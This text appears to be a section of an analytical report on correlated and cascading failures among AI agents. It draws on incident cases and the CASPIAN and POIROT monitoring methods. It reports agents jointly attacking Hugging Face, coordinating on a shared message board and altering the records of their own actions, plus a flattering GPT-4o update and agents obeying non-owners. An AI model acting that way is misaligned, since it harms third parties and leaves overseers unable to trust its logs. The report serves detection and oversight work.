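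The logs also lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had altered the records of some actions. They apparently did so only in small tests, though better-disguised alterations would have been harder to find.

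The investigators relied on AI agents to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers, which created the same common mode problem as with the two temperature sensors. The reading agents overlooked a large amount of data in one early chart, invented differences between two datasets, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not catch them lying, but could not rule it out.

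OpenAI was slow to recognise that its agents were responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company learned this when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. One possible sign was an outage on July 4, caused by the volume of agent activity. Reading a single transcript would not have revealed this problem, because it came from the agents' combined activity.

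OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the safeguards in the company's public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigation did not test that claim.

### A faulty update and a two-week test

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. The update was a common cause that exposed every conversation using the new version to the fault, without contagion between conversations. Restoring the old version fixed every instance.

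Every instance had this fault, so testing one could in principle have caught it. OpenAI's evaluations and a small trial with users looked good but did not measure flattery well enough. The number of instances determined how many people the fault reached.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week live test of interacting agents that had email, a chat service, persistent memory and control of a computer. Twenty researchers worked with the agents, and some tried to make them misbehave. The eleven case studies include unsafe practices that spread from one agent to another, which is contagion. Others, such as an agent obeying someone who was not its owner, are failures of a single agent and involve neither contagion nor correlated failure. The cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for them.

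| Case | Common cause | Contagion | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Model, impossible tasks, false belief about scoring | News of the break-in, assignments | Both |
| Mass exit on July 12 | Probably an external process | No sign of it | Probably common cause |
| GPT-4o update | New model version | None | Common cause |
| Unsafe practices in *Agents of Chaos* | Possibly similar models and instructions | Agents adopted practices from one another | Contagion, perhaps both |

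### Counting simultaneous failures

The simplest way to detect correlated failures is to count how many instances fail in the same period and compare the count with what independent failures would produce. Suppose 50 instances each fail in 1% of hours. If the failures are independent, five or more instances fail together in about one hour in 6,900. An alarm set at five would go off by chance slightly more than once a year, so two alarms in a week would deserve attention.

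Hours with extreme failure counts are rare, and hours when all instances fail are rarer still, so estimating their frequency directly takes a long time. The variance of the hourly counts provides an earlier warning. If all N instances have the same failure rate, the ratio of this variance to the variance expected from independent failures is 1 + (N − 1)r, the factor already used for the effective number of agents, where r is the average correlation between instances. With 50 instances, a ratio of 1.49 therefore means that r is about 0.01.

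A ratio above 1 may have a harmless explanation. If each instance fails in 2% of daytime hours and never at night, the average failure rate is 1% and the ratio is about 1.49, even if instances fail independently within each hour. The analyst can remove this effect by calculating the expected failures separately for day and night. The same adjustment works for other known factors, such as the model version, the type of task or a recorded outage. Any residual correlation has a cause that the analyst has not yet identified.

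Adjusting for shared conditions can hide real correlation. An analyst who adjusts for the average failure rate in each individual hour will find almost no correlation, because the adjustment removes the effect of every event that affects many instances at once. Adjusting for server load can also hide contagion. If failed instances retry their work and overload the server, the load is part of the cascade, not an outside factor.

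### Estimating the branching number from logs

If the log shows which failures started by themselves and which followed from others, it gives an estimate of the branching number, or further failures per failure:

R = 1 − (starting failures / all failures)

If 40 starting failures grew into 100 failures in total, R is 0.6. Logs seldom have labels for the starting failures, so analysts may use a time window instead, for example by counting a failure as a starting failure if no other instance failed in the previous ten minutes.

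This can make independent failures look contagious. A thousand independent instances that each fail once in a hundred hours produce ten failures an hour. By chance, 81% of those failures come within ten minutes of an earlier one, so the formula gives an R of 0.81 when the true value is zero. With 50 instances and the same window, it gives 0.08. An operator who expanded the deployment from 50 instances to a thousand might conclude that failures had become much more contagious.

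To correct for chance, the analyst can shift each instance's log by a different random number of whole weeks. This removes the links between instances while keeping the daily and weekly patterns. If the shifted logs also give 0.81, there is no evidence of contagion.

The formula also doesn't show how quickly a large cascade spread at first, because growth stops when few agents are left to join. If an attack starts with one agent and ends with 700, then 699 of them followed, and R is 0.999 regardless of how the attack spread. Counting the followers of the early participants, while most of the population could still join, gives a better estimate of the early spread.

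### When a common shock looks like contagion

Shifting the logs can't separate contagion from a common shock, because it breaks up the pattern of failures that either one produces. A common shock can also look like contagion in the logs. Suppose a provider releases a faulty update at 10:00, and each instance loads it the next time it restarts. A few instances fail in the first minutes, hundreds more fail over the next hour, and the failures tail off once every instance has restarted, although no instance affected another.

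Checking whether instances that were in contact with a failed instance fail more often isn't enough either, because instances that work together often share a provider. Consider a thousand instances, half of which use the provider with the faulty update:

| Provider | Read a failed instance's output? | Instances | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Yes | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| Faulty | No | 100 | 20 (20%) |
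| Sound | Yes | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Sound | No | 400 | 4 (1%) |

The update explains the whole difference between the 16.2% failure rate of instances that read a failed instance's output and the 4.8% rate of the others. If the failures were contagious, instances that read such output would have failed more often than others with the same provider, but they failed at the same rate.

Investigators can distinguish correlated failures from cascading ones by comparing instances that have the same shared factors but different contacts. They need records of what each instance read and when. Totals alone, as in Kohli's fragility index for markets, are not enough.

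The direction of contact also helps distinguish contagion from a common shock. If A reads B's output but B never reads A's, contagion through that link can only make A fail after B. A common shock that affects both equally should make each fail first about equally often.

The data on the Hugging Face attack cover only agents that used the message board, so they can't be fully compared with agents that had the same model and an equally impossible task but never found the board. Such agents would show the effect of the shared causes alone. The evidence for contagion comes from tracing particular messages to the agents that read and acted on them. This is good evidence that the news spread, but it doesn't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face without that news.

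### Hidden shared suppliers

An analyst can hold a shared factor fixed only if someone has recorded it. Two services with different names may run on the same model or rent the same servers, and their customers may not know. Their suppliers may also depend on other suppliers. An analyst who did not know which instances in the table above used the faulty provider would see only the two overall rates and probably conclude that the failures were contagious.

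OpenAI's agents shared a dependency of this kind. They ran in separate environments but installed software through the same internal service, and the message board was on that service. A diagram of only the agents and their environments would have made them look isolated.

Operators can reduce the problem by logging the exact model version, prompt version, documents and tools behind each action, and by asking vendors what their own products depend on. If two supposedly unrelated services keep failing in the same hours after the analyst has accounted for every known factor, they may share an unrecorded dependency, and their suppliers are worth investigating.

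### Planting a harmless marker

When logs don't show whether a behavior spread between agents or had a common cause, an experiment can help. The operator gives one randomly chosen agent a harmless phrase that appears nowhere else and watches which other agents repeat it. A common cause can't produce the phrase, so each repetition must have come through some link between agents. If 200 such trials produce 60 direct repetitions, the branching number for that phrase is about 0.3. Tracing the phrase may also reveal unlisted links.

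Xie and colleagues' code word was a marker of this kind. It spread much more readily than their plainly worded false claims, so a marker shows where information can travel but not how readily agents will believe an error.

An operator who suspects contagion in a real failure can test for it by randomising contact between agents, for example by briefly delaying messages chosen at random. If the agents that received their messages on time fail more often than those whose messages were late, the messages are contributing to the failures.

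Markers, such as a test phrase in a shared memory, need cleaning up after an experiment because they could reach new agents long after it has ended. In July 2026, a later set of agents rediscovered the message board and adopted a method of signing messages that the first set had left behind.

### CASPIAN

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, built a monitor that looks for cascades while agents are still working. It covers four channels: messages, shared memory, the results of tools, and records of how agents carry out their tasks. After each turn, it works as follows:

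1. For each pair of agents that could affect each other, it estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict the other's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history already predicts.
2. It arranges the estimates in a table of who influences whom and calculates the table's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂. These measure the strength of the two strongest patterns of influence.
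3. It starts a watch if λ₁ and the sum of the two values both grow and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ rises. In ordinary teamwork one pattern dominates, whereas in the cascades they studied the second pattern caught up.
4. It declares a cascade at once if there is a strong enough path through the network and either the ratio has jumped or the influence covers several channels. Otherwise it waits for about 1/(1 − ratio) turns to see whether the pattern persists.

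Suppose λ₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and λ₂ from 0.3 to 0.6. Their sum grows from 1.3 to 1.8 and the ratio λ₂/λ₁ from 0.3 to 0.5, so the watch starts, and any waiting period lasts two turns.

One of the conditions, the test for a jump, seems redundant. It compares the relative rise in the ratio with its absolute rise. Because the ratio is below 1, the relative rise is practically always larger, so by the published formulas the test passes whenever the watch is on.

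Venkatesh and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,908 recorded runs from four agent frameworks, with 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 79% of attacks overall and 74% within five turns, but 61% with access only to messages. On the AutoGen framework, it detected 87% of attacks, compared with 71% for a language model that read the entire record afterwards and 65% for the best alternative monitor.

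The detection rates for the LLM Debate framework are inconsistent. The rate is 84% in the comparison with rival monitors, but the rates in the breakdown by benchmark and attack type are between 72% and 76%, which can't average to 84%.

Even at the overall rate, most of the monitor's alarms would be false if cascades are rare. If one run in a thousand contains a cascade, then in 100,000 runs the monitor would catch about 79 of the 100 cascades and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. An operator could use it to choose which runs to inspect, but probably not to shut down a system automatically.

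After an alarm, the monitor labels the agent with the strongest outgoing influence as the origin. This was correct in 73–86% of the successful attacks, depending on the benchmark and framework. The monitor also labels the agent that amplified the cascade most and the one that relayed it. All three labels were correct in 33–51% of cases.

The influence estimate accounts for an agent's own history but not for inputs that two agents share. If one agent reacts to news a turn before another, the first agent's behaviour helps to predict the second's, and the monitor may record an influence that did not exist. After a common shock, it would also identify one agent as the origin even though none was. The tests covered attacks that manipulated intentions, tools, memory and coordination, but no shared outage or update, so the monitor's error rate for such shared events is unknown.

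### POIROT

The agents that carried out a task can also help find where a failure began. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), they review the task's record and vote on which component caused the failure. The candidates include sensors, data feeds and people as well as agents, so the agents can identify a shared input as the cause.

The researchers compared four versions with a single evaluator running on the same language model. Agents voted from the record alone, after writing a private assessment, after reading everyone's assessments, or after questioning one another as well. These are the shares of failures that each method attributed exactly right with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, leaving out the vote from the record alone:

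| Test | Single evaluator | After private assessment | After sharing assessments | After questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks | 31% | 55% | 58% | 58% |
| Simulated rehabilitation clinic | 17% | 63% | 58% | 42% |
| Simulated trading firm | 54% | 85% | 36% | 67% |

Voting after a private assessment beat the single evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test. It was still wrong in 15% to 69% of cases, depending on the combination, and did worst in the clinic, where several faults could occur at once.

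Sharing the assessments caused herding. In the trading firm, one data feed contained financial results dated after the day being simulated, an oddity unrelated to the planted faults. Most agents mentioned it in their assessments. When they voted privately, they usually named the component with the problem they thought most serious, but after reading one another's assessments, many also accused the analyst who used the feed. The share of cases with a unanimous vote rose from 0% to 55%, and the innocent analyst often received at least as many votes as the real culprit.

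Many agents kept the right suspect and added a wrong one, unlike agents in an information cascade. The result was similar, though, because the votes were no longer independent. Questioning broke up the unanimity but did not restore the accuracy of the private votes.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage over the single evaluator, because the vote count selects as many components as there were actual faults. The single evaluator had to decide how many to name, as an investigator of a real failure would, and sometimes reported no fault. Every test session also contained a failure, so the results don't measure how often components would be falsely blamed when nothing had gone wrong.

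Asking the agents would also have been unreliable in July 2026, because many of them were trying to alter the records of their own actions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues planted misleading faults, but that is different from a group of agents agreeing to hide something.

Neither method proves that the agent it identifies caused the failure. A stronger test is to rerun the task several times with only that agent's output corrected. If the failure usually disappears, that output contributed to it. If the failure persists because the other agents make the same mistake from the same document, then looking for the agent that erred first was the wrong approach.

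### Incidents without a denominator

An incident report describes a deployment that failed. Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many similar deployments did not fail. OpenAI withheld the exact number of ExploitGym agents, saying only that it was at least tens of thousands. About 6% of the agents used the message board if OpenAI launched 20,000, but only 1.3% did if it launched 90,000.

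The missing count also makes it hard to compare causes. The research model accounted for about 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of agents on the two models, those on the research model were about 19 times as likely to join the attack, but if it launched them in the same proportions as the attackers, they were equally likely to join.

Publicity distorts the evidence further, because only large cascades attract investigations. Suppose the true branching number is 0.5, so the average cascade has two failures. In the Poisson model used earlier, about 1.4% of cascades still reach ten or more failures. If only those become public, their average size is at least ten, and a branching number estimated from that average will be 0.9 or higher.

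Correlated failures can go unreported because nobody compares the logs of different instances, or because the failures look like unrelated complaints from different customers. A lack of reported incidents is therefore not evidence of safety. To estimate how often correlated failures occur, operators would have to record how many agents they ran, for how long and with which shared components, including in weeks when nothing went wrong.
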